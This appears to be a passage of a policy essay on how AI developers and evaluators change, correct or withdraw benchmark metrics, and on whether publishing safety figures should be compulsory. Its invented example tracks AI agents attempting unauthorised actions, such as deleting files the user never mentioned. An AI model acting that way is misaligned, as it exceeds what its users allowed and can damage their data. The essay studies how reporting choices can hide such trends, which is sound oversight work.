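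METR also tested other choices it could reasonably have made. If it had used only its private tasks, the horizon for Opus 4.6 would have been 40% shorter, at 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. METR traced the drop to a handful of public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well, and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Whoever defines a metric can therefore change one model's value substantially without making a mistake. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even the enlarged task collection was nearly saturated, so further redefinitions are likely.

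### Correcting the questions

A summary metric can also change when the benchmark behind it is corrected. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. According to the log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 123 problems in the main set and removed 5. In Tier 4, the hardest set, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

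Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, of which 19 turned out to be faulty. If a correct answer to a faulty problem never earned credit, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version and 100% on the new one. Real models' scores may change less, since models also fail many sound problems and can sometimes give the answer marked correct for a faulty one.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores on version 2 were higher "across the board" but that models ranked in a similar order. So a reader can still use the old scores to see which of two models was better at the time. But anyone who compares an old model's score on version 1 with a new model's score on version 2 will mistake the effect of the repaired questions for an improvement in mathematical ability.

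Epoch AI also kept the old results online. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* has its own log, in which even routine software upgrades get a new version number. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem because more and more models were running out. It then reran some recent, high-performing models.

In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The marking of one was wrong, so Epoch re-marked the answers that models had already given, and five entries in its table gained a point. The other fault was in the problem itself, which made the old answers useless, so Epoch reran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Two of them solved the corrected problem.

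The weakness of this approach is that models Epoch didn't rerun keep their scores from the smaller text allowance or the faulty problem, in the same series as models with newer scores. Rerunning only strong models saves money and probably leaves the top of the ranking right. But it can also make progress look faster, because the scores of older, weaker models don't include any gain from the improved test.

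### Withdrawing a flawed test

Sometimes a test turns out to be too flawed to repair. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 after engineers had screened an older collection for faults. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete such tasks without help as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in OpenAI's safety framework.

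In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. To pass one of the faulty tasks, a model had to give a function a name that the task description never mentioned.

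About 82 tasks, or 16% of the set, were faulty, so a model with no inside knowledge would have struggled to score more than 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Models were getting close to the highest score the test allowed, but a reader could easily have mistaken the small gain for a slowdown in AI coding progress.

OpenAI also found a fault that raised scores. The tasks come from public code, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of the official solutions or task descriptions, so they must have seen at least some of the material in training. The amount could vary from model to model, so adding the same number of points to each would not correct the old scores. Even two scores on the same version may not be comparable.

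OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks were broken, and retracted its recommendation. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks could score at most 70%, so the top model must have passed a fair number of broken ones. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, and on others a model may have guessed an unstated requirement. Some of the 57-point rise may therefore not reflect real improvement, though most of it could.

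Records kept by outsiders also suffered. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety had said its public dashboard would track the new test, which it expected to give a clearer signal.

Both of OpenAI's notices describe the faults well, with counts, methods and worked examples, but cover the consequences less thoroughly. In the later notice, OpenAI acknowledged that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety and that test results inform its release decisions. But it didn't name any past decision that relied on either benchmark, or say whether it had reviewed any such decision.

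### Rewording a threshold

A developer can also leave every score alone and change the wording of the threshold they are judged against. The Opus 5 card contains two versions of the same threshold, which show how much the wording can matter. The framework's version is "dramatic acceleration", for reasons that "likely relate" to automated AI research. When Anthropic judges whether the threshold has been met, it looks for "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its own progress.

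The working version usefully specifies a number, but it is harder to meet in some respects. A single jump, like the one Anthropic believes it saw with Mythos Preview, might be dramatic without being sustained. "AI-attributable" also seems to require firmer evidence about the cause than "likely relate". So a model could meet the framework's wording but not the version Anthropic applies. Anthropic used the same approach for Mythos 5, so it didn't invent the stricter reading for Opus 5. But a reader who sees only the verdict can't tell which version Anthropic applied.

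Changing a single figure in a threshold can have a large effect. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that companies can adapt. In the August 2025 version, an AI model reaches one of the cyber thresholds if it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Time horizons measured on general software tasks suggest what would happen if a developer raised the reliability to 80%. At 50% reliability, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80%, the horizons were 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 32 minutes for the OpenAI model, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The change would move Opus 4.5 much further from an eight-hour threshold and reverse the order of the two models.

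For changes like this, readers mainly need to see the old text next to the new. METR provides such a comparison for the August and November 2025 versions of its example framework, and the newer version has a section for a changelog. With the comparison, readers can spot even small edits. For example, the August version requires strong security only for models at least as capable as some "open-weight model available on the market". In November METR changed this to a model "whose parameters are publicly available for download", which could also cover a downloadable model that no company has put on the market. A changelog entry such as "clarified security requirements" would not have shown that difference.

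### A test for a break in series

A change to a metric breaks a series if the same model, tested on the same day, would get a different value under the old and new definitions, because that difference can't come from progress in AI. Chance can also produce a difference, so testers need to repeat the runs or rescore the old ones under the new definition.

METR's March correction is the easiest case because METR fitted both curves to the same runs, so the difference can't be due to random variation between runs. Opus 4.6 gets about 14.5 hours with the faulty formula and about 12 with the correct one, which creates a break in the series. METR could fully repair the break by recalculating every model's value, without rerunning any models.

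For Anthropic's index, the answer is also yes, but the difference is small. Mythos Preview gained 0.6 points, which hardly affects the finding that it was well above the old trend. But Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by only 0.8 points, and a shift of 0.6 could remove most of a lead that small. Whether the break is a material change therefore depends on whether the reader wants to compare a model with the trend or with another model.

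When Anthropic added a harder version of the training speed-up test to its research tasks, it ran both versions on the same models. Opus 5 achieved a speed-up of 68.54 times on the easy version and 14.19 times on the hard one, and Mythos 5 achieved 69.61 and 8.36, so results from the two versions don't belong in the same series. The easy result is about five times the hard one for Opus 5 and eight times for Mythos 5, so a reader who used one model's ratio to convert the other's score would get it wrong.

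Opus 5 would score 68.54 on the easy version whether or not Anthropic gave the result any weight in its decision. The series therefore has no break, and a reader who looked only for jumps in the numbers would not notice that the test no longer counted toward the decision.

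## When a change of metric hides a trend

Two accurate numbers can mislead a reader who doesn't know that the definition changed between them. Suppose a developer tracks unauthorised actions by its AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a file system or an email account. An agent might, for example, delete files that the user never mentioned. The developer can count every attempt, or only the attempts that succeed because no safeguard stops them.

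| Unauthorised actions per 1,000 sessions (invented data) | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 8 | 12 | +50% |
| Completed actions only | 5 | 6 | +20% |
| What the developer publishes | 8 | 6 | −25% |

The developer publishes attempts for the first quarter and completed actions for the second. Readers see a 25% fall, although attempts and completed actions both rose. If the developer has 100,000 sessions a quarter, neither rise is likely to be due to chance.

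The published change is the product of two factors:

6/8 = 6/5 × 5/8

The first factor is the real growth in completed actions. The second is the gap between the two definitions in the first quarter, which is unrelated to any change in the agents' behaviour. Because of that gap, completed actions could have risen by 60%, from 5 to 8, before the published figure showed any increase.

If the developer also published either the 12 attempts from the second quarter or the 5 completed actions from the first, readers could compare the same metric across both quarters and see the rise.

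A developer that had just improved its safeguards could still have a sound reason to switch to counting completed actions, since those are the ones that do damage. Safeguards stopped 6 of the 12 attempts in the second quarter, compared with 3 of the 8 in the first. But the agents also attempted unauthorised actions more often, which matters to anyone who plans to run the model without those safeguards.

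### Four premises

The example shows only that a change of metric can hide a trend. The argument that developers might take advantage of this has four premises: the developer sees the results before choosing what to report, it benefits more from some results than others, outsiders can't recompute the old metric, and readers don't treat a missing number as bad news. If all four are true, a developer has a motive and an opportunity to hide a bad trend, but that doesn't show that any developer has done so.

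The first premise describes the usual way of writing a system card, in which staff run the tests, look at the scores and then draft the text. It is weaker if the developer has registered in advance what results would falsify its conclusions, because the developer then has less room to choose after seeing the scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, under which developers would state what results would have falsified their conclusions and whether they had registered those conditions in advance.

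Developers want high scores on some tests and low scores on others. A high coding score attracts customers, while a high score on a bioweapons test may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. A lower figure for unauthorised actions always looks better. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of what similar pressure has led to in other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Both companies were eventually found out, so developers also have a reason to be honest.

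Outsiders can recompute some old metrics themselves, but even to rerun a public benchmark, they need to know the settings. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. When a developer and an outsider had both reported the same result, the developers had provided 0.0% of these settings and the outsiders 16.6%.

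Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported any result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. This shows that second reports are rare, but not that they are impossible. The premise is much stronger for an operational statistic, because the developer holds the session logs and nobody else can count the attempts.

The fourth premise is the least tested. Some economists argue that readers should assume the worst about any number a company withholds, in which case withholding it would gain the company nothing. Nobody seems to have directly tested how readers of system cards respond when a number is missing. But the premise may not matter when a developer redefines a metric. In the invented example, both reports give a figure for unauthorised actions, so readers would have no reason for suspicion unless they noticed that the definition had changed.

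### Switched outcomes in clinical trials

The best evidence on undeclared changes of metric comes from medicine. In a medical trial, researchers judge a treatment by metrics called *outcomes*, such as the number of deaths within a year. They have to choose the outcomes before the trial starts, and they record them in a protocol and a public registry.

Switching the reported outcome after seeing the data makes false findings more likely. If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, it has a 46% chance of appearing to work on at least one of twelve independent outcomes. A researcher who is free to switch can report whichever outcome appeared to work.

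In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that tells authors to report every pre-specified outcome and explain any change. The team took each trial's outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began, or from the registry if no such protocol was public. It then looked for each outcome in the published paper. The team counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the authors disclosed the switch.

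The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). Authors had correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes, which are the main basis for judging a trial, and 55% of the secondary ones. They had declared only 13.7% of the outcomes they added, leaving 365 undeclared, more than five per trial.

So undeclared switching was the norm in journals that had publicly endorsed a rule against it. The study doesn't establish that researchers were hiding bad results, and the team deliberately didn't comment on motives. A 2015 systematic review, which Goldacre and colleagues summarise, comes closer to addressing this. Eight of the studies it covered had examined how switching affected statistical significance, and they found that it favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see all the outcomes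 that researchers had measured.

Much of the misreporting may have come from misunderstanding. Goldacre's team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", although the guideline allows changes as long as authors declare them.

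In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues studied the researchers' replies to see how well they understood correct reporting. Most replies in *The Lancet* contained further misunderstandings. For one trial, the team found three different sets of pre-specified outcomes in two registries and a protocol, which looks more like confusion than deliberate deception.

COMPare also supports the third premise. The *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that interested readers could compare a paper with its protocol and registry entry themselves. The COMPare team had found that this took one to seven hours per trial. Anyone checking an AI developer's metrics this way would usually have no registry to start from.

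The comparison with AI is limited because researchers in these trials switched outcomes within a single study, whereas a developer changes a metric between one report and the next. COMPare therefore measures how often experts make undeclared choices about what to report, not how often those choices hide a trend. The COMPare team also added two measures that weren't in its original protocol, and it declared both in the paper, as the guideline requires.

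### Private testing on a chatbot ranking

The closest evidence from AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π:

chance that model A beats model B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model at once, under code names, and had been free to publish only the best result. They counted 27 such versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They attributed each anonymous model to a developer by asking the model who had made it, so some of these attributions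 may be wrong.

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good, because the top score is usually partly due to luck. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The more widely the scores vary, the more points this adds.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives two different results. A summary box reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, which implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. The main text reports about 50 points from 20 versions, which implies a standard deviation of about 27. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread arbitrarily. In LMArena's analysis, testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the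 gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

Singh and colleagues also experimented on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

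Fresh votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but developers still have the advantage of choosing the version that Arena's voters happen to like best. LMArena considers this a benefit of testing because it helps developers find their best model, though the public never sees the other versions' scores.

Meta had already caused a dispute by entering an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its first reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena emphasised that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, objected that this missed the point, since a developer could test dozens of versions and release whichever scored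 highest.

The paper has weaknesses as evidence of concealment. Several of its authors disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. The authors never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't calculate how much Meta gained from the practice. They also object to choosing among models on one metric, and don't describe a developer replacing a metric to hide a trend.

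Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's operators had quietly stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. The operators have since tightened their rules. In LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, they promised to keep a public list of retired models from June 2025. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), they mark a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that offers a model on the site before its full release must also confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

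Developers may still test several versions in private. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site shares those results only with the developer, who can also withdraw a version during testing. Arena hasn't adopted Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, which was to permanently publish the score of every tested version. If a model is already public, the developer can't withdraw it once testing has begun, and Arena publishes the score at the end.

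### Innocent reasons for a change

Developers and testers often have good reasons to change metrics. Anthropic dropped a cyber test that it considered saturated, OpenAI stopped using a coding test whose answers had leaked into training data, and METR corrected an error in its formula. Keeping the old numbers would have left readers worse informed in all three cases.

Sometimes the old definition measures the wrong thing. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site used to score models' use of the command line by how many turns they took to recover from an error, so a model that made no errors earned no credit. In October 2026 Arena switched to counting failures per command and renamed the metric. It explained why many models had moved on the leaderboard and promised to publish recalculated scores.

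Two weeks earlier, Arena had made a similar change to its score for how well models respond to correction. Arena acknowledged that the newest frontier models had an advantage the old score missed. A change of metric can therefore favour some companies and still be an improvement.

A developer may also withhold a result because the details are dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give such details to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Danger is a more convincing reason to withhold test questions and methods than to withhold an overall rate. An attacker would probably gain little from learning that agents attempted 12 unauthorised actions per 1,000 sessions.

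Another possible reason is the extra work, since staff have to rerun old models or maintain two definitions, often while working to a launch deadline. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this time pressure also makes errors more likely. Goldacre's team dropped its plan to continue monitoring trials, partly because of the workload. Workload is a weaker excuse in the invented example, because if the developer records whether each attempt succeeded, it can calculate both counts from the same logs with little extra effort.

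Some of these reasons don't apply to every metric. A benchmark can saturate or leak, but a rate of 8 unauthorised actions per 1,000 sessions can still rise or fall substantially, and it has no test questions to leak. If the developer in the example cited saturation or leakage, readers would have good reason to doubt the explanation.

A change in the mix of cases can also hide a trend, even if the metric's definition stays the same. Singh and colleagues found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total on Chatbot Arena in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so votes from the two dates reflected different mixes of prompts. The same could happen with agent sessions. Suppose unauthorised attempts rise from 20 to 22 per 1,000 long sessions, and from 2 to 3 per 1,000 short ones. If long sessions shrink from a third of the total to a sixth, the overall rate still falls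 from 8 to about 6 per 1,000, and readers would again see an improvement even though both rates had risen.

### Telling concealment from an ordinary change

A single change that happens to flatter the developer is weak evidence. Suppose that one metric change in ten is an attempt at concealment, that these always flatter the developer, and that innocent changes do so half the time. The chance that a flattering change is an attempt at concealment is then:

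0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%

The one in ten is invented, but the calculation shows how much such evidence can raise the suspicions of a reader who starts out fairly trusting. Failing to announce the change adds less to the suspicion than one might expect. COMPare found that about 86% of the outcomes added to trial reports were undeclared, and nobody showed that all the researchers responsible were hiding something.

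A long run of flattering changes would be stronger evidence. If each change had an even chance of making the developer look better, eight in a row would do so by luck only once in 256 times. But the odds may not be even, because correcting faulty questions tends to raise scores, as it did on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A developer that honestly repairs its capability tests will therefore often look better afterwards. It would help to know whether the developer applies its reasons consistently, for instance by dropping every saturated test and not just those on which a rival is ahead.

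Dates can be better evidence than patterns of why a developer changed a definition. If a document shows that the developer chose the new definition before the second quarter began, that quarter's figures can't have prompted the choice. If the developer chose it after seeing those figures, they may have prompted the change, but there may also have been another reason.

An auditor with access to the logs could also continue the old series. If attempts fell in the second quarter, the switch hid no rise in that series. A figure of 12 would prove that the switch hid a rise, but not that the developer intended it to. Proving intent would take further evidence, such as internal messages in which staff compared the two figures and chose the lower one because it looked better.

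### Whether any developer has done it

No one appears to have shown publicly that an AI developer dropped or redefined a metric to hide a trend. The dispute over Llama 4 was about which version of the model Meta submitted to a ranking, and the ranking's metric did not change. SpaceXAI's switch to a revised honesty test left readers unable to compare its newer models with Grok 4, but that alone is not evidence that the company meant to hide a trend.

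McCaslin and colleagues describe selective reporting in safety tests. Some reports give results only for models with their safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed them. In claims about general capability, companies have also tested many versions to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. McCaslin and colleagues say similar problems could arise in future safety reporting.

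No case has been proven, but that is only mildly reassuring, because the proof would usually be in figures that the developer hasn't published. Outside measurement could make it harder to hide a trend. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which uses real agent sessions to measure failures such as unauthorised actions. A developer can't redefine that metric, although the sessions may not resemble those of its own customers.

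## Whether publication should be compulsory

Even without a law, a developer may have to publish a bad result if readers assume the worst about anything it leaves out. Some economists have argued for this reason that compulsory disclosure is a waste of money.

### How silence can force a company to publish

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made the argument in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom imagined a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can withhold any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom suggested that the same model could describe a regulated company trying to influence its regulator.

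Suppose that many developers each measure the safety of their model on a scale from 0 to 100, that every score is equally common, and that nobody can lie. If all of them stayed silent, readers would assume a score of 50 for each, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Once those developers had published, readers would assume an average of 25 for the rest, so every developer above 25 would gain by publishing too. The score readers assumed for silent developers would keep falling, to 12.5, then to 6.25, until only a developer with a score of 0 had no reason to publish.

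Economists call this process *unraveling*. If it worked perfectly, a disclosure law would add costs without giving readers any new information. But Milgrom derived full disclosure only when communication costs nothing and the reader can detect that the salesman is withholding something. In another version of his model, the salesman reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the later research and lists further conditions, such as that sellers must know the quality of their own product and that quality must be measurable on a single scale. Dranove and Jin found that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many markets. Restaurants, for instance, have not usually shown customers their hygiene reports until a regulation forced them to.

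### Why some developers can stay silent

Readers may not know whether a company has a result to withhold. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. If some managers have no forecast and can't prove it, others can pretend to have none.

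Suppose that a quarter of the developers in the example never ran the test. Readers can't tell them from developers that are hiding a bad score, so they have to assume some average of the two groups. The process then stops early, at this score:

lowest published score = 100 × √q / (1 + √q)

Here q is the share of developers without a result. When q is a quarter, the formula gives 33, so every developer that scored below 33 stays silent and readers assume it scored 33. Even if only 1% of developers lack a result, the worst 9% of the others can stay silent, because readers can't tell them apart from developers that have no result.

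A company can also hide part of a record. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a trader with many low returns who pretends to have a shorter trading record. An AI developer could likewise start its published series of incident rates after the worst quarter.

Costs have a similar effect. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, only those scoring above 20 will publish. The silent developers then average 10, which is also what a developer scoring 20 would have left after paying to publish. According to Dranove and Jin, the economist Boyan Jovanovic showed that if cost is the only reason for silence, a mandate produces more disclosure than society should want. This is a serious objection to a mandate for ordinary products. It is weaker when a product also puts people who never buy it at risk, as a model that helps someone attack a hospital's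 computers does, because neither the developer nor its customers have to consider the benefit of warning those people.

Readers may also be too trusting when a developer leaves a number out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who read system cards seldom get that feedback, because they rarely learn what a missing number was.

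For dangerous-capability tests, Dye's explanation seems to fit AI developers best. In the six weeks before xAI published its card for Grok 4, readers couldn't tell whether the company had done little testing or had found something bad. The same is true of operational statistics. OpenAI's users don't know whether the company counts how often its models delete files without permission, so they can't conclude much when it doesn't publish a rate.

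The possible harm from disclosure better explains why developers withhold measures of how fast AI is speeding up their own research. A developer that has already calculated such a number can publish it at almost no cost, but rivals might learn from it. A developer with a good score may also keep quiet because it might have to go on publishing when the score falls, a reason Dranove and Jin mention for sellers with high ratings.

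Even developers that publish may time publication to suit themselves. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which someone with dated evidence reveals bad news only once it is too old to change what the reader believes about the present. An AI developer that behaved this way would publish a model's bad score only after a newer model had replaced it. A duty to publish would therefore need a deadline.

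A column on VoxEU, a site for economic policy research, draws the more modest lesson from experiments like Jin's that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means. A law could do this by requiring each developer to state which tests on a list it had run and which results it was withholding. That would remove the doubt that Dye described. But it would still rely on readers to be suspicious of withheld results, and a developer with a damaging result could admit to withholding it.

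### What outsiders do with published figures

Developers can withhold statistics because unraveling fails, but a mandate is worth having only if somebody uses the numbers. Outsiders have already used figures that developers published voluntarily to check claims, compare companies and look for signs of acceleration.

In April 2026 Anthropic published the slopes behind its claim that progress had sped up with Claude Mythos Preview. If the recent period starts at Opus 4.5, the company's capability index rose by 15.5 points a year before that model and 28.8 points a year after it. If it starts at Opus 4.6, the index rose by 15.7 points a year and then by 67.4. Outside analysts estimated from Anthropic's chart that the index gained about 8 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about six months. They compared possible explanations,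 such as a larger model or more computing power. When Anthropic reported nine days later that Opus 4.7 was on the old trend, the analysts could see that the faster pace had not carried over to the next model.

Outsiders also questioned Anthropic's reasoning. The company estimated that its staff would need to become about 40 times as productive for the pace of progress to double. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is close to a doubling. Anthropic put the actual gain at about fourfold, so the disagreement affects how near the company was to its own threshold. The fourfold figure came from an informal, voluntary poll on the company's messaging system, which received 130 responses from staff. Anthropic printed the poll in its next system card, and readers noticed that it included a sample answer of 1.25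 times, which might have influenced the responses. Nobody outside the company could have raised either point if Anthropic had published only its conclusion.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was more sceptical of the jump. He used one of Anthropic's own models to convert the Mythos Preview value to the scale of Epoch AI's public index, and the result was less impressive. Another analyst found that Naam's value for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, didn't match the public one. Neither could settle the matter without Anthropic's unpublished benchmark scores. In September 2026 Naam examined the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on AI's role in their research, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

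The most ambitious comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, mostly from system cards, policies and other public documents. They also sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven experts then graded the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and Mistral, a French developer, came last with an F.

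The institute acknowledges a basic weakness in its evidence. Companies control what they disclose, so graders struggle to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and they have to assume that official reports are true. A developer with good practices can therefore get a bad grade because it discloses little. If every company had to publish the same core figures, the grades would depend more on safety and less on openness.

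The argument for seeing acceleration early is the most important and the least certain. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, convened people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss AI systems that do AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that the evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

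They give three reasons for the gaps. Companies have little incentive to pay to collect such data. The data may be commercially sensitive, since how a company uses AI in its research can be part of its advantage over rivals. Companies may also share data selectively, for example to support a story that attracts investors.

Publication could matter a great deal, because the participants broadly agreed that research might accelerate enormously inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems came into use. But Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the argument, because experts start from such different assumptions about how research works that they can read the same figures in opposite ways. Measures of companies' internal AI use also tend to lag behind changes in capability. Publication would give outsiders a better chance of noticing an acceleration,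 but they could still miss it or argue about it until it was well under way.

### Objections and replies

Companies object that the figures would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic publishes little about its internal measures of research acceleration "for competitive reasons". A rival might learn from a breakdown of where and how AI had sped up research. A single figure for the overall speed-up reveals much less, though rivals could still infer from it that some new method was worth looking for. The objection therefore supports limiting the detail more than withholding the figures altogether. A rule that covered every leading developer would also reduce the harm, since each company would learn about its rivals too.

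A compulsory number can become a target. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that public report cards led hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improved the hospitals' scores and may have left patients worse off. They also point out that a seller may invest in the kind of quality it has to report and neglect other kinds. An AI developer that had to publish its rate of unauthorised actions could lower it by steering customers away from long, difficult sessions. A regulator could then require separate rates for short and long sessions, but each extra breakdown makes the report harder to read. Developers already compete on numbers they choose themselves, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, so gaming would not be new to the industry, and a mandate could shift it toward numbers that matter more.

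Publishing some results could help an attacker. A developer can publish a rate without the test questions and attack methods, but comparisons between companies are harder to make safe. If every developer published how often its safeguards against bioweapons requests failed, a would-be attacker would know which model to try first. It would make sense to let a developer publish such a rate after fixing the weakness, or report it only to a regulator.

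Readers may also treat a rough figure as an exact one. After the Mythos Preview card came out, an outside analyst combined the largest of Anthropic's slope ratios, 4.28, with an assumed doubling time of three months for METR's time horizon. Starting from a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the analyst calculated 87 hours for Mythos Preview. The analyst warned that all the numbers were extremely uncertain, and the result is far above anything METR can measure reliably. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute scored Anthropic 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, but both scores are averages of letter grades from a handful of experts.

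Margins of error would help, but many readers would ignore them. The better reply is that people make estimates even when developers withhold the data. Without Anthropic's range of ratios, outsiders would have had to extrapolate from even less data.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that a mandate could penalise developers for reporting honestly. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note that an honest report can damage a developer's reputation, give evidence to people who want to sue it, and put it at a disadvantage if competitors stay silent. They also warn that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Economists found the same problem in theory. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish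 whatever it found.

The competitive disadvantage is actually worse without a mandate. A developer that volunteers a rate of 12 unauthorised actions per 1,000 sessions looks worse than a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival's rate is 20. If both have to publish, the honest developer comes out ahead. (Candour does happen without a mandate. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers a model in which uncertainty about the cost of disclosure leads firms to reveal unfavourable news regularly.)

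Kolt and colleagues suggest addressing the risk of lawsuits with a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects companies from liability for what they report. They note that environmental and financial regulation already contain such rules. The protection would have to be narrow, so that a developer could not escape responsibility for a dangerous product by reporting the danger.

The risk that developers will test less depends on how lawmakers write the duty. If a developer must publish the results of every test it runs, it can avoid publishing bad results by running fewer tests. If it must run a named test and publish the score, it cannot skip that test, but it can still put little effort into drawing out what the model can do. The risk is smaller for rates calculated from session logs, because developers need many of the logs to run their service.

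Toner and colleagues worry that strict requirements could fix a list of measures that later turns out to be wrong, and could give company lawyers more say over what staff share. Benchmarks now saturate within months, so lawmakers who named one in a statute would probably regret it. They could avoid much of this problem by writing the purpose into the law and letting a regulator update the list. The loss of informal contact is harder to prevent. Some of CSET's participants who had worked in government spoke well of AI companies' willingness to share information informally, and nobody has measured how much of that sharing would be lost.

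### Confidential filing or publication

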